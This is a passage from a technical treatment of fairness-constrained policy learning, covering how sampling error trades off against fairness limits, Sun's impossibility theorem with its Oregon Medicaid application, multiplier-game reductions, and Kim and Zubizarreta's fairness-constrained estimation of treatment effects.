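In practice, analysts draw V(δ) or a similar curve from predicted effects. Rolf and colleagues studied how using predictions distorts the curve for policies that choose people by predicted scores for two objectives, such as profit and social welfare. The best curve attainable from the predictions is still concave, but it never rises above the curve from exact scores. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that people with given predictions have those values on average, the best such policy adds up the predicted scores with the chosen weights and treats everyone with a positive total. Otherwise, this policy's loss in the weighted objective, compared with using exact scores, is at most the weighted sum of the two scores' mean absolute errors.

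The cost of fairness can be higher on a lower curve. Suppose that, in the uniform example, the learner can see only each person's group. The average effect is 0.1 in group 1 and −0.1 in group 0, so the best policy treats all of group 1 and none of group 0, for welfare of 0.05 and a gap of 1. Under equal treatment rates, the two groups' effects cancel and welfare is zero. The cost of parity rises from 0.005 to 0.05, and from 4% of welfare to all of it, because the learner can no longer identify the people whose treatment could be changed with little loss of welfare. If the learner can't see the group either, it can't treat the groups differently, so the gap and the cost of parity are both zero.

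Experiments by Rolf and colleagues (2020) show how predictions can fail at the extreme. In one, they chose which abalone (a shellfish) to harvest, weighing profit against the ecological benefit of taking older animals. Scores trained on 33 animals still gave a usable trade-off, but with 16 the ecological score was so poor that putting any weight on it made the ecological outcome worse. In another, on 39,817 YouTube videos, the predicted curve was steep at first, with a 0.1% loss of engagement raising average predicted quality by 1.1%. Near the other end, a further 0.3% of quality required giving up 5.2% of engagement. They checked the curve against 541 hand-labelled videos and found that it understated the performance achieved, though these videos had also been used to train the quality score. They note that a predicted curve can just as well overstate performance.

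## How constraint slack trades against estimation error

A learner with only a sample must bound the estimated unfairness Δ̂(π) instead of Δ(π). The bound it uses, called the empirical slack, can be less than, equal to, or greater than δ.

### Relaxed and tightened limits

Suppose that, with high probability, every policy π in the class has estimated welfare Ŵ(π) within ε_W of its true value and estimated unfairness Δ̂(π) within ε_F of its true value. The learner maximizes Ŵ(π) among policies with Δ̂(π) ≤ δ + a, where a can be positive or negative.

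The learned policy π̂ then has true unfairness of at most δ + a + ε_F. To bound its regret, consider the best policy whose true unfairness is at most δ + a − ε_F. Its estimated unfairness is at most δ + a, so the learner could have chosen it. By the same argument as for unconstrained regret, π̂ has at most 2ε_W less welfare than this policy. Therefore

violation ≤ ε_F + a,

regret against V(δ) ≤ 2ε_W + V(δ) − V(δ − ε_F + a).

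The violation can reach ε_F + a, and the learner may forgo up to ε_F − a of its allowed slack. These amounts sum to 2ε_F for any a, so the choice of a only divides a fixed uncertainty between fairness and welfare.

| Empirical slack | Violation at most | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| δ + ε_F (relaxed) | 2ε_F | 2ε_W |
| δ (plug-in) | ε_F | 2ε_W + V(δ) − V(δ − ε_F) |
| δ − ε_F (tightened) | 0 | 2ε_W + V(δ) − V(δ − 2ε_F) |

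Theorists mostly relax the constraint they impose on the sample. The best δ-fair policy then always passes the sample check, so the regret bound doesn't depend on the shape of V. Bian and colleagues do this when they estimate their set of undominated policies. The tolerance they use is at least a constant times the errors in their two unfairness estimates, which guarantees that the estimated set contains the benchmark policy. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a general version for classification and regression, with bounds on excess loss and excess unfairness that vanish as n grows.

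Nothing so far has used the concavity of V. It matters for converting the tightened learner's loss, V(δ) − V(δ − 2ε_F), into a price per unit of error. If V is concave, its slope is steeper to the left of δ, so the loss is at least 2λε_F, where λ is the multiplier at δ, and at most 2ε_F times the multiplier at δ − 2ε_F. For small errors the two nearly agree, and regret is roughly 2ε_W + 2λε_F. Concavity also gives a bound that needs no multiplier. A lottery between the best policy at slack δ and the best policy at slack 0 shows that the loss is at most

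(2ε_F/δ)·[V(δ) − V(0)], provided 2ε_F ≤ δ.

If V is not concave, even a tiny error can noticeably reduce welfare. In the earlier example, the three deterministic policies A, B and C have welfare of 1.00, 0.93 and 0.90 and gaps of 0.30, 0.15 and 0. With δ = 0.15, any tightening rules out B in favor of C, which lowers welfare by 0.03.

Tightening the constraint can also rule out every policy. This happens when the margin ε_F exceeds δ, because estimated unfairness is never negative. The usual fallback is to treat nobody, which has a treatment-rate gap of zero in every population but gives up the whole welfare gain. A common margin for all policies is larger than necessary for some of them, because it treats the known gap of treating nobody as if it were as uncertain as a very noisy estimate. A margin proportional to each policy's standard error avoids this.

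### How large the margins are

In the example with uniform effects, two groups of equal size and δ = 0.05, the best policy treats about half of each group. For a single fixed policy with these treatment rates, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√n, so the one-sided 95% margin is about 1.645/√n. The table shows how much policy value is lost by tightening the constraint by this margin when the effects are known and only the treatment rates are uncertain.

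| n | Margin | Tightened slack | Welfare lost if the sample gap is accurate | Welfare lost if the sample overstates the gap by the full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.052 | none | – | – |
| 4,000 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| 16,000 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| 64,000 | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

At n = 1,000 the margin exceeds the limit, so no policy can meet the tightened constraint. If margins are instead scaled to each policy's standard error, a learner that may randomize can still meet it by applying a policy with a sample gap of zero to a random 96% of people and treating nobody else. This shrinks the margin to 0.05 and lowers welfare by about 0.007. At n = 4,000 tightening typically lowers welfare by 0.0011, less than 1% of the attainable 0.127. For comparison, the standard error of a single policy's estimated welfare gain at this sample size is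 about 0.01 if the outcome is success or failure and the data come from a fifty-fifty experiment.

Relaxing the constraint at n = 4,000 raises the empirical slack to 0.076. If the sample gap is accurate, this adds 0.0009 to welfare, but the true gap could be as high as 0.10, twice the limit. For treatment-rate gaps of this kind, tightening the constraint improves fairness a lot and reduces welfare very little, once the sample is large enough to allow it.

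Controlling the welfare gap reduces the gain much more. In the same experiment, its one-sided margin at n = 4,000 is about 0.036, and the multiplier is p_1 = 0.5 instead of 0.0375. Tightening a limit of 0.05 by that margin lowers the gain by 0.018, or 14% of the unconstrained gain.

These margins are for a single policy chosen in advance. A learner that searches over a class of policies needs a margin that holds for all of them simultaneously. Covering 1,000 policies by dividing the 5% error probability among them raises the factor from 1.645 to 3.89, and the margin at n = 4,000 from 0.026 to 0.061. Reducing it back to 0.026 would take about 22,000 records. This correction is too conservative when the policies overlap, because their errors are correlated. A small group also widens the margin. If group 1 makes up 10% of a sample of 4,000, the single-policy margin grows from 0.026 to about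 0.043, because it depends mainly on the 400 records from that group.

A treatment-rate gap depends only on X and S, so records without treatments or outcomes can improve its estimate. An administrative register of 400,000 people would reduce the single-policy margin to 0.0026 and the typical welfare loss from tightening the constraint to 0.0001, even if the experiment that measured the effects had only 4,000 participants. The register must describe the population to which the policy will apply, and it does not reduce ε_W.

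### Sun's impossibility theorem

The bounds above do not rule out a method that guarantees both no violation and vanishing regret. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, proved that no such method exists under three premises. Sun studied welfare programmes with a budget, where the learner must estimate both the benefit and the cost of making someone eligible. The policy must maximize average benefit while keeping E[π·R] at or below a limit, where R is the cost per person. A one-sided limit on the treatment-rate gap has the same form, with R equal to 1/p_1 for members of group 1 and −1/p_0 for members of group 0.

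Sun's 2021 draft includes a fairness example, in which a rule follows the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as closely as possible while limiting the difference in false positives between Black and white defendants. Estimating that difference requires data on who later reoffends, so the constraint is uncertain in the same way as a budget constraint.

Here, a method is uniformly feasible if the probability that Δ(π̂) exceeds δ tends to zero as n grows, even in the least favourable population for each n. It is uniformly optimal if, for every fixed ε > 0, the same holds for the probability that W(π̂) falls below V(δ) by more than ε. Feasibility therefore counts violations of any size, whereas optimality allows a small loss of welfare.

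The first premise, contiguity, requires a population P₀ in which some policies meet the limit exactly, and a sequence of populations Pₙ in which each of those policies exceeds the limit by at least a constant divided by √n. The populations Pₙ must approach P₀ so quickly that any event whose probability vanishes under P₀ also has vanishing probability under Pₙ. The premise is mild because a sample of size n generally can't detect shifts of order 1/√n with certainty.

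If the constraint binds, the best permitted policy under P₀ has unfairness of exactly δ. Separation then requires every permitted policy with a different level of unfairness to have welfare at least a fixed amount below that policy's. The learner therefore cannot move slightly inside the limit while losing only a little welfare.

Policies A, B and C satisfy the last two premises at δ = 0.15. B is the best permitted policy, its gap is exactly 0.15, and the only other permitted policy, C, is worse by 0.03. Contiguity holds if the learner must also allow for populations in which B's gap is 0.15 + 1/√n.

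Suppose a method is both feasible and optimal when the population is P₀. With probability approaching one, it selects a permitted policy whose welfare is close to the best, and by separation such a policy has unfairness of exactly δ. By contiguity, the method also selects such a policy with probability approaching one when the population is Pₙ. But every such policy violates the unfairness limit under Pₙ, so the method is not feasible there, however large n becomes.

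The plug-in rule, which applies the limit δ directly to the estimated gap, can reject a policy that meets the limit or select one that violates it. When B's true gap is 0.15, its estimated gap exceeds 0.15 in about half of all samples, and more data do not make this less likely. The rule then picks C and loses 0.03. When B's true gap is 0.15 + 1/√n, with equally sized groups and treatment rates near one half, B violates the limit, but the rule still selects it in about 16% of samples at every sample size.

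Sun gives an example in which both failures occur in the same population. Everyone benefits from a programme, eligibility depends on a threshold, and over one stretch of thresholds the newly eligible people don't enrol and so cost nothing. The best threshold is at the far end of this stretch. If the sample slightly overstates the cost, the plug-in rule stops before the stretch and loses the benefits of everyone in it. If the sample understates the cost, the rule goes past the end and overspends. As n grows, the probability of each failure tends to one half, and the overspending shrinks but the loss of benefits doesn't.

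Programmes with such cost-free ranges may not be rare. In a 2024 revision, Sun cites Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's estimates that 14 of 133 welfare programmes had zero or negative net cost to the government. The analogous case for a fairness limit is a policy class with few options near the limit, such as a short list of administrative rules.

### Two rules and the Medicaid application

Since no rule can have both properties, Sun proposed one rule for each. The mistake-controlling rule tightens the limit. It maximizes estimated welfare among policies for which

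Δ̂(π) ≤ δ − z·(standard error of Δ̂(π)),

and it treats nobody if there are none. The critical value z comes from simulating the joint distribution of the estimation errors across the whole class, so that in large samples the probability of admitting any violating policy is at most, say, 5%. If this probability goes to zero as n grows, the rule is uniformly feasible. In populations where the constraint does not bind, it can be optimal as well, as long as z grows more slowly than √n.

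The trade-off rule puts a price on violations. It maximizes

Ŵ(π) − Λ·max(Δ̂(π) − δ, 0),

where Λ is the most welfare that the decision-maker would give up to avoid one unit of violation. The rule is uniformly optimal because the best δ-fair policy pays no penalty, so in the population the winner has penalized welfare of at least V(δ). It follows that the violation is at most [W(π) − V(δ)]/Λ, and Sun proved that the learned policy satisfies this bound with probability approaching one. With sampling error, the same argument gives regret of at most 2ε_W + 2Λε_F. If V is also concave and Λ exceeds the multiplier λ at δ, the violation is at most 2(ε_W + Λε_F)/(Λ − λ). A very large Λ therefore doesn't help. The violation bound approaches 2ε_F while the regret bound keeps growing, and the rule behaves more and more like the plug-in rule.

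Sun applied the rules to Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Oregon's rule at the time covered adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. Sun let this threshold vary with the number of children in the household, provided that the cost per enrollee did not exceed that of the existing rule. Sun measured welfare as the share of people reporting good health. The data covered 10,135 people from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which the state allocated eligibility by lottery.

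The cost estimates were very noisy. Making everyone in the sample eligible would have exceeded the budget by an estimated $358 per enrollee, with a standard error of $97. Sun computed z over a grid of 1,331 combinations of thresholds and obtained 2.56. A single policy would need a z of 1.645. Dividing the error probability equally among all 1,331 policies would give nearly 4, so accounting for the overlap between them makes the margin considerably smaller.

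The mistake-controlling rule cut eligibility, especially for people without children, and chose a policy estimated to cost $140 less than the limit. The trade-off rule valued a move from poor or fair health to good health at $60,000. It raised the thresholds for households with children and chose a policy estimated to cost $110 more than the limit.

Sun then treated the Oregon sample as the true population, drew 500 samples of the same size from it and applied each rule to every one. The figures below are from the 2024 revision. Welfare losses are relative to the best policy within the budget.

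| Rule | Draws over budget | Draws with welfare below the best affordable policy | Average welfare loss | Average cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 35.4% | 87.0% | 6% | −$3 |
| Mistake-controlling | 8% | 98.6% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off | 79.6% | 37.6% | −2% | +$105 |

In this population, universal eligibility would raise the share in good health by 4.0 percentage points, and the best policy within the budget raises it by 3.8. A policy that is nearly certain to stay within the budget loses 60% of that 3.8-point gain. In the uniform example, the safety margin reduced the gain only slightly because treatment rates are easy to estimate, whereas medical costs vary enormously between people. A limit on differences in outcomes between groups is likely to be closer to the Medicaid case.

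The mistake-controlling rule also exceeded the budget in 8% of draws, against a nominal 5%, so its large-sample guarantee held only approximately with about 10,000 people. The trade-off rule worked as Sun intended, but it broke the limit in four draws out of five. Such a rule suits a budget that the government can exceed by borrowing, but it is much harder to defend when δ is a legal requirement and there is no agreement on how much weight violations should get.

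The December 2025 revision of Sun's paper keeps the impossibility theorem and offers the trade-off rule as the alternative. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in 2026.

### When the theorem does not apply

The impossibility theorem applies only when no violation is allowed, however small, so it does not rule out the relaxed learner, which may slightly exceed the fairness limit. With empirical slack δ + ε_F, regret is at most 2ε_W and the violation is at most 2ε_F. Both go to zero uniformly over populations for a class of finite VC dimension. A regulator who accepts a violation that shrinks at the rate 1/√n can therefore have nearly optimal welfare.

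Randomization can also avoid the difficulty by removing the separation premise. Sun restricted the problem to deterministic policies but remarked in the 2021 draft that the proof extends to random ones. The proof does extend if separation still holds, but random policies usually violate separation when the fairness limit δ is above zero. Mixing the best policy with one that treats nobody gives policies slightly inside the limit with only slightly lower welfare. In the example, a lottery that assigns 49% of people to A and the rest to C has a gap of 0.147 and welfare of 0.949, compared with 0.150 and 0.950 for an even split. By the lottery bound above, the tightened learner then has no violation and regret of at most 2ε_W + (2ε_F/δ)·[V(δ) − V(0)]. For any fixed δ above zero, this regret bound vanishes uniformly. The same is true of a deterministic class that is rich enough for V to be continuous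 with a bounded slope.

Exact parity is different because no policy can have a gap strictly below a limit of zero. Read literally, Sun's contiguity premise fails at δ = 0, because a policy that treats nobody has a gap of zero in every population. But the proof only needs the premise for policies with close to the best welfare, and these treat people differently according to X. A small, undetectable shift in one group's distribution of X moves these policies' gaps away from zero. So if the best parity policy is appreciably better than treating everyone alike, no method can guarantee both exact parity and nearly optimal welfare from a sample.

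If the learner has complete knowledge of X and S in the target population, the problem disappears for treatment-rate limits, even with deterministic policies and δ = 0. The learner can then compute every gap exactly, so the set of permitted policies is the same for every population it has to consider.

### Multiplier methods as a game

The remaining problem is computational, because the learner has to maximize estimated welfare over a large class subject to the empirical slack, and ordinary software for fitting classifiers doesn't support such constraints. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) solves this by replacing the constrained problem with a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. The paper uses classification error, but the method also works for estimated welfare.

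They treat the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses policies, and a constraint player, who chooses multipliers. The learner's payoff is estimated welfare minus each multiplier times the amount by which the policy exceeds the corresponding limit. A two-sided limit on the treatment-rate gap needs two multipliers, one for each direction.

1. The constraint player sets the multipliers. They start out equal, and their sum can never exceed a cap Λ.
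2. The learner finds the best policy for these multipliers. If λ is the first multiplier minus the second, the learner subtracts λ/p_1 from the score Γ of everyone in group 1 and adds λ/p_0 to the score of everyone in group 0. It then fits a classifier to the signs of the adjusted scores, weighting each person by the score's absolute size.
3. The constraint player puts exponentially more weight on a limit that the new policy exceeds and less on one that it satisfies.
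4. Both players average their choices so far. For the learner, this average is a lottery over all the policies it has chosen. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by replacing its average with some other choice.

The averaging is essential because the policies chosen in individual rounds may not converge. With policies A, B and C and a limit of 0.15, the learner keeps switching between A, which exceeds the limit by 0.15, and C, which is below it by the same amount. The average approaches a policy that chooses A or C with equal probability.

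The cap on the multipliers affects how strictly the final policy meets the limit. Suppose the final lottery exceeds its empirical slack by b. The constraint player could put the whole cap on that limit and leave the learner with Ŵ − Λb. Since neither player can gain more than ν by switching, this must be at least the estimated welfare of any permitted policy, minus 2ν. If average outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the welfare of two policies differs by at most 1, so

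b ≤ (1 + 2ν)/Λ.

With doubly robust scores, the 1 becomes the range of estimated welfare, which can exceed 1. Agarwal and colleagues' full bound on the violation adds statistical error of order 1/√n_s for each group, where n_s is the number of records from group s. Excess error over the best fair classifier is at most 2ν plus a term of order 1/√n. These rates hold for most common classes of classifiers.

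The bound is a reason to choose a very large cap Λ, but the number of rounds needed can grow as Λ²/ν². To keep computational error below statistical error, Agarwal and colleagues let Λ grow as √n and ν shrink as 1/√n, so the worst-case number of rounds grows as n². Concavity allows a much smaller cap. Exceeding the slack by b can raise estimated welfare by at most λb, where λ is now the multiplier in the sample. Replacing the 1 in the argument with λb gives b ≤ 2ν/(Λ − λ). In the uniform example, with λ near 0.0375 and ν = 0.005, a cap of 1 keeps the excess to about 0.01. The general bound requires a cap of about 100 for the same result, and up to 10,000 times as many rounds.

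With a single limit, the capped game solves the same problem as Sun's trade-off rule with penalty weight Λ, except that it allows lotteries. The constraint player's best reply is to apply the full cap Λ if the policy exceeds the limit and zero otherwise, so the learner maximizes Ŵ(π) − Λ·max(Δ̂(π) − δ̂, 0), where δ̂ is the empirical slack. Agarwal and colleagues treat the cap as a computational device that should grow with n, while Sun treats it as a judgment about how much a violation matters.

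Agarwal and colleagues relax the empirical slack, and the constants in their theorem are very conservative. In the uniform example with n = 4,000 and an error probability of 5% per estimate, their condition requires a margin of at least 0.155, even if the class is so simple that its complexity adds nothing. The empirical slack would be about 0.21, and the unconstrained policy has a gap of only 0.20, so the constraint would usually have no effect. In their experiments, they tried slacks from 0.001 to 0.1. The theorem is useful for showing how fast both errors shrink, but much less useful for setting the slack in a particular application.

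*Fair Regression* (2019) extends the game and its guarantees to predictions of continuous outcomes.

If a lottery is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of multipliers and keeping the single policy with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. With two groups, the grid has one dimension. With four, it has three for equal treatment rates and six for equalized odds (equal rates among people with the same true label), which they considered too many to search. A grid search also can't find policies like B that no multiplier selects. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), which uses a similar game for sequential decisions with many overlapping groups, also produces a mixture of policies. The paper suggests that a user who wants a single policy could evaluate the ones in the mixture and take the best, but the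 assurance that this policy meets all the constraints at once is only probabilistic.

### A two-stage method that uses the variance

*Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Zhou, 2024) adapted the game to policy learning and replaced its worst-case constants with estimated variances. In this setting, an agency can recommend a treatment but can't compel anyone to take it, as when it texts people to remind them to renew their food benefits. The fairness constraint limits the difference between groups in how many people take the treatment.

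When a policy can only recommend treatment, the gap in take-up depends on how people respond, so data on X and S alone can't determine it as they can when treatment is compulsory. Recommending treatment to nobody leaves any existing gap in place, so a strict limit may be impossible to meet even if the population is known. Zhou gives a separate calculation of which limits are feasible. The form of the optimal policy changes less. When recommendations never reduce take-up, the response to a recommendation multiplies both the benefit and the effect on the gap, so the thresholds for τ are the same as with compulsory treatment.

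The method first splits the data randomly in half. On the first half, it estimates the outcome and response models and plays Agarwal and colleagues' game to obtain a preliminary lottery over policies. It records which limits bind and estimates the variance of each group's contribution to the constraint under this lottery. It then uses the second half to select the final policy, with two changes. The empirical slack is now δ plus a margin based on the estimated variances, and additional constraints keep the final lottery close to the preliminary one, both in estimated welfare and on the limits that were binding.

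In the uniform example, treating recommendations as binding, the variance-based margin at n = 4,000 is about 0.047, less than a third of the 0.155 that Agarwal and colleagues' condition requires. It is still nearly twice the ordinary single-policy margin of 0.026. (Zhou's formula multiplies the rate by the variance, where a normal margin would use the standard deviation, but in this example the two are similar.)

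The regret bound has three parts:

regret = O( complexity term + σ̄·√(log(1/q)/n) + χ² ),

which holds with probability 1 − q. Here σ̄² is the largest variance of the difference between the welfare scores of two nearly optimal policies, and χ² is the mean squared error of the estimated outcome and response models. The complexity term plays the role of √(v/n), but it also scales with σ̄ instead of with the worst policy in the class. The bound on violation has the same form, with the variance of the constraint in place of the variance of welfare.

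Considering only nearly optimal policies helps because they treat most people identically, and those people add no noise to the comparison. In the uniform example, the best policies for slacks of 0.05 and 0.04 treat only 0.5% of people differently. At n = 4,000, the difference between their estimated gaps has a standard error of 0.002, compared with 0.016 for each gap alone.

This advantage applies more directly to regret than to violation. Regret depends on comparisons between policies, but a fairness limit applies to the size of the gap itself. If the sample understates the gap, it will do so for nearly all the good policies, and knowing precisely that one policy's gap is 0.01 smaller than another's does not show that either is within the limit. Zhou's violation bound compares the final policy's constraint value with that of the best fair policy, and the learner still has to estimate the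 size of the gap from the sample. Splitting the data also increases the sampling error in each stage by about 40%, because each stage has only half the records.

*Policy learning under constraint* (2026) also combines multipliers with sample splitting, for policies that maximize a primary outcome while limiting the risk of an adverse event. It assigns each person a score and converts the score into a treatment probability, rather than searching over policies directly, which makes the estimated objective convex for any fixed multiplier. It then updates part of the initial outcome estimates separately for each multiplier using targeted learning, which adjusts a fitted model to reduce bias in the quantity of interest. The same method could in principle handle a fairness limit, because that is also an average over the people a policy treats.

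## Regret when fairness is imposed on estimated treatment effects

The learners described so far search over policies and measure the unfairness of each one. Kim and Zubizarreta (2023) instead estimate the treatment effect τ subject to a fairness limit and then treat everyone whose estimated effect is positive. Standard software solves the estimation problem in one pass, without a game or a lottery. However, the limit applies to the estimated effects, and decisions based on them can still be unfair.

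### Least squares with a fairness limit

Kim and Zubizarreta approximate τ by a weighted sum of k chosen functions of X and S, such as powers and products of the covariates. Write b for the vector of these basis functions, β for the weights and f = β′b for the fitted effect. In the population, the weights solve

minimize E[(Y(1) − Y(0) − β′b)²] subject to |E[u·β′b]| ≤ δ,

where the fairness function u determines which kind of unfairness the limit controls. For parity it is

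u = (1 − S)/p_0 − S/p_1.

Then E[u·f] is group 0's average fitted effect minus group 1's, and the two averages may differ by at most δ. The slack δ is therefore in units of the outcome, not percentage points of the treatment rate. Several limits can apply at once, each with its own u and δ.

In the sample, the doubly robust score Γ takes the place of Y(1) − Y(0). Expanding the square and dropping the term without β leaves a quadratic program:

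minimize ½·β′Mβ − β′a subject to |β′c| ≤ δ,

where M, a and c are the sample averages of bb′, Γ·b and u·b.

When the basis contains a constant and S, the limit shifts each group's fitted effects by a constant. This is because setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero moves f by a multiple of u, which takes a single value within each group. If group 1's average exceeds group 0's by g > δ without the limit, the fair fit subtracts p_0·(g − δ) from everyone in group 1 and adds p_1·(g − δ) to everyone in group 0. Treating people with positive fitted effects then amounts to using group-specific thresholds, in the same ratio as under the best policy with a treatment-rate limit. However, these thresholds move only until the groups' average fitted effects are within δ of each other, regardless of the treatment rates.

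In the uniform example with δ = 0, the thresholds match those of the best parity policy because the two groups' effect distributions differ only by a shift.

### Why the errors multiply

Consider the part of the score that estimates Y(1), which is m₁ + (D/e)·(Y − m₁), where m₁ and e are estimates. Among people with given characteristics, let μ₁ be the true average outcome with treatment and e₀ the true probability of treatment. The expected score then differs from μ₁ by

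(e₀/e − 1)·(μ₁ − m₁).

Each factor is the error of one model. Suppose e₀ is 0.55 but the estimate e is 0.50, and μ₁ is 0.6 but the outcome model predicts 0.5. The outcome model alone is off by 0.10, weighting alone (averaging DY/e) is off by 0.06, and the combined score is off by 0.01.

Kim and Zubizarreta prove that the estimated weights β differ from the population solution by an amount of order 1/√n plus the same product of the two models' root-mean-square errors. A parity limit adds no modelling error, since c depends only on X and S.

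This changes if the fairness constraint compares average effects only among people with τ > 0, a criterion called positive balance. The learner must then estimate who those people are. Accuracy of order 1/√n requires the largest error of the outcome models, raised to the power of the margin exponent α, to be of order 1/√n too. In the usual case, α = 1, the largest error must therefore shrink at that rate, and flexible machine-learning methods don't achieve this.

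Under further conditions, the estimated weights are approximately normal in large samples, so an analyst can compute confidence intervals for them. The conditions exclude populations in which the fairness limit holds with equality but its Lagrange multiplier is zero. In *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, Kim (2025) proves a similar result for predicting outcomes when treatment becomes more or less common, and that result also covers the multipliers.

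### The regret bound and the margin condition

Kim and Zubizarreta's benchmark is the policy "treat if τ > 0", the best of all policies and not only of those the basis can express. Up to a constant, they bound regret by

A^(1+α) + R^(1+α) + F^(1+α).

A is the approximation error, the largest difference between τ and the best unconstrained least-squares fit. It is zero if some combination of the basis functions equals τ. R is the estimation error, the product of the two models' errors plus a term of order 1/√n. F is the fairness term,

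F = ‖Σ √λ_j·u_j‖·‖b‖,

where the sum runs over the limits and ‖·‖ is a root mean square. The multiplier λ_j here measures fit instead of welfare. It is the reduction in mean squared error per unit of extra slack in limit j, and it is zero when that limit doesn't bind. If no limit binds, F disappears.

The power 1 + α comes from the margin condition, under which the share of people with |τ| ≤ t is at most (t/η)^α. If no fitted effect is off by more than ε, the policy can make mistakes only for people with |τ| ≤ ε. Their share is at most (ε/η)^α, and each mistake loses at most ε, so regret is at most ε^(1+α)/η^α. In the uniform example, the share with |τ| ≤ t is 2t, so α = 1. Errors of up to 0.05 can then lead to mistakes for at most 10% of people, with a loss of at most 0.05 each, so regret is at most 0.005. Halving the errors to 0.025 divides this bound by four.

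That argument requires the largest error to be small. If only the root-mean-square error is known to be small, the power falls to 2(1 + α)/(2 + α). When α = 1, the power is 4/3, so halving the error divides the bound by about 2.5.

When the basis can express τ exactly and α = 1, the estimation term is of order 1/n. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) credits Kitagawa and Tetenov with adapting the margin condition to policy learning, and they obtained n^(−2/3) in the same case. The faster 1/n rate depends on the strong assumption that a fixed list of k functions describes everyone's treatment effect.

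The condition also concerns only effects near zero, but a fairness limit moves the thresholds away from zero. In the training-course example, nobody in group 1 has an effect near zero, but a binding treatment-rate limit moves the group's threshold from zero to the effect that all its type B members share. A fast rate against the unconstrained optimum therefore doesn't imply a fast rate against V(δ).

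### What the bound leaves open

The estimation term shrinks as n grows, but the fairness term stays the same while a limit binds.

Kim and Zubizarreta's bound is an upper bound, so the true loss may be far smaller or zero. It therefore can't establish that fairness and attainable welfare trade off, as they conclude, or quantify the cost of fairness, which they describe their work as the first to do in policy learning. In the training-course example, the average effect is 10 points in group 0 and 2.5 in group 1, so with δ = 0 the fair fit lowers group 0's effects by 3.75 points and raises group 1's by the same amount. Type A's fitted effects become 16.25 points in group 0 and 23.75 in group 1, and type B's become −8.75 and −1.25. No effect changes sign, so the policy still treats only type A. Regret is zero and the treatment-rate gap is still 30 points, even though the limit binds and F is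 positive.

The fairness term is also looser than necessary. With a single limit, the weights move by an amount proportional to λ, not √λ. In the uniform example, relaxing δ from 0 to 0.10 halves λ and divides the true welfare loss by four, but it only halves F². The bound therefore does not reflect how little welfare is lost in the first reductions in unfairness.

The square root comes from a step in the proof that replaces each limit on a gap with a penalty on the squared gap. As shown earlier, no finite penalty of this kind closes a gap completely, so the step fails at δ = 0, the setting that Kim and Zubizarreta use in their experiments. Working with the limits directly gives a finite shift and repairs the argument.

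The bound also gives no guarantee about how unfair the resulting decisions are.

### Fair effects, unfair decisions

Suppose the treatment effect in group 0 is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and in group 1 it is 0.25 with chance 0.8 and −1 with chance 0.2. The average effect is zero in both groups, so τ satisfies the parity limit at δ = 0. With a suitable basis, the method returns τ and treats everyone who benefits, which is 50% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so the treatment rates differ by 0.30 even though δ = 0.

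If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 0.35. Closing the gap would mean withholding treatment from three in eight of group 1's beneficiaries, which would lower the average gain by 0.0375, or 11%. F is zero in this population, so it doesn't reflect the loss from equalizing treatment rates either.

A small difference in average effects can also accompany a very large difference in treatment. If fitted effects are normal with means 0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, the treatment rates differ by four percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.02 they differ by 99 points, because nearly everyone in one group is just above zero and nearly everyone in the other is just below. Kim and Zubizarreta give a similar example in an appendix. (They put the gap at one half when the two distributions don't overlap, but it approaches one.)

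They suggest that positive balance greatly reduces the problem. It compares how much people benefit, not whether they receive the treatment, and it does not equalize treatment rates. In the example with averages of zero, group 0's beneficiaries gain 1 on average and group 1's gain 0.25, so positive balance registers a gap of 0.75 even though every beneficiary in both groups gets the treatment. Limiting differences in higher moments as well as in means, which they leave for future work, is more promising. It would detect the difference in spread between the two groups, but the optimization problem would no longer be convex.

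Kim and Zubizarreta acknowledge that their method makes effect estimates fair rather than policies, and they announced a further paper with an estimator for fair policies. That paper does not seem to have appeared. It isn't in ML Anthology's *Kim, Kwangho*, a list of machine-learning conference papers that runs to 2026, though a statistics journal could have published it. *Toward Fair and Robust Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2022) described a framework for fair treatment rules, but that workshop paper came before the announcement. In the 2025 paper, Kim still applies the fairness limits to a predicted outcome and mentions optimizing over treatment rules as future work.

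### The simulation

In the 2023 simulation, the groups are the same size and τ = X₂³/2, where X₂ is normal with variance 1 and mean 1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. Kim and Zubizarreta fitted effects to samples of 2,000, evaluated the resulting policies on fresh samples and repeated this 500 times for limits between 4 and 0. As the limit tightened, welfare hardly fell at first, then fell faster, and the loss reached about 0.13 at the strictest setting. In this population, the best policy gains 1.05 on average over treating nobody, so the loss is about 12% of the attainable gain.

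They also compared their estimator with versions that used only an outcome model or only inverse-probability weighting. When the sample size increased from 2,000 to 10,000, regret fell fastest with the doubly robust scores, as expected from the theory.

The population is simple enough to calculate what the limit does when the learner knows it exactly. The average effects are 2 and −2, so a limit of 4 has no effect. With a basis that contains a constant, S and X₂³, the results are:

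| Limit on the difference in average effects | Thresholds for τ, groups 1 and 0 | Treatment rates, groups 1 and 0 | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0 | 84%, 16% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.5 | 50%, 50% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 40%, 60% | 0.12 |
| 0 | 2, −2 | 28%, 72% | 0.30 |

A limit of 3 equalizes treatment rates and loses about 5% of the attainable gain. Tightening the limit further creates a gap in the other direction and loses more welfare, so the strictest limit on effects is far from the fairest policy. Kim and Zubizarreta report a smaller loss at δ = 0 and more balanced treatment than before. They list no constant among their basis functions, which may have prevented the full shift.

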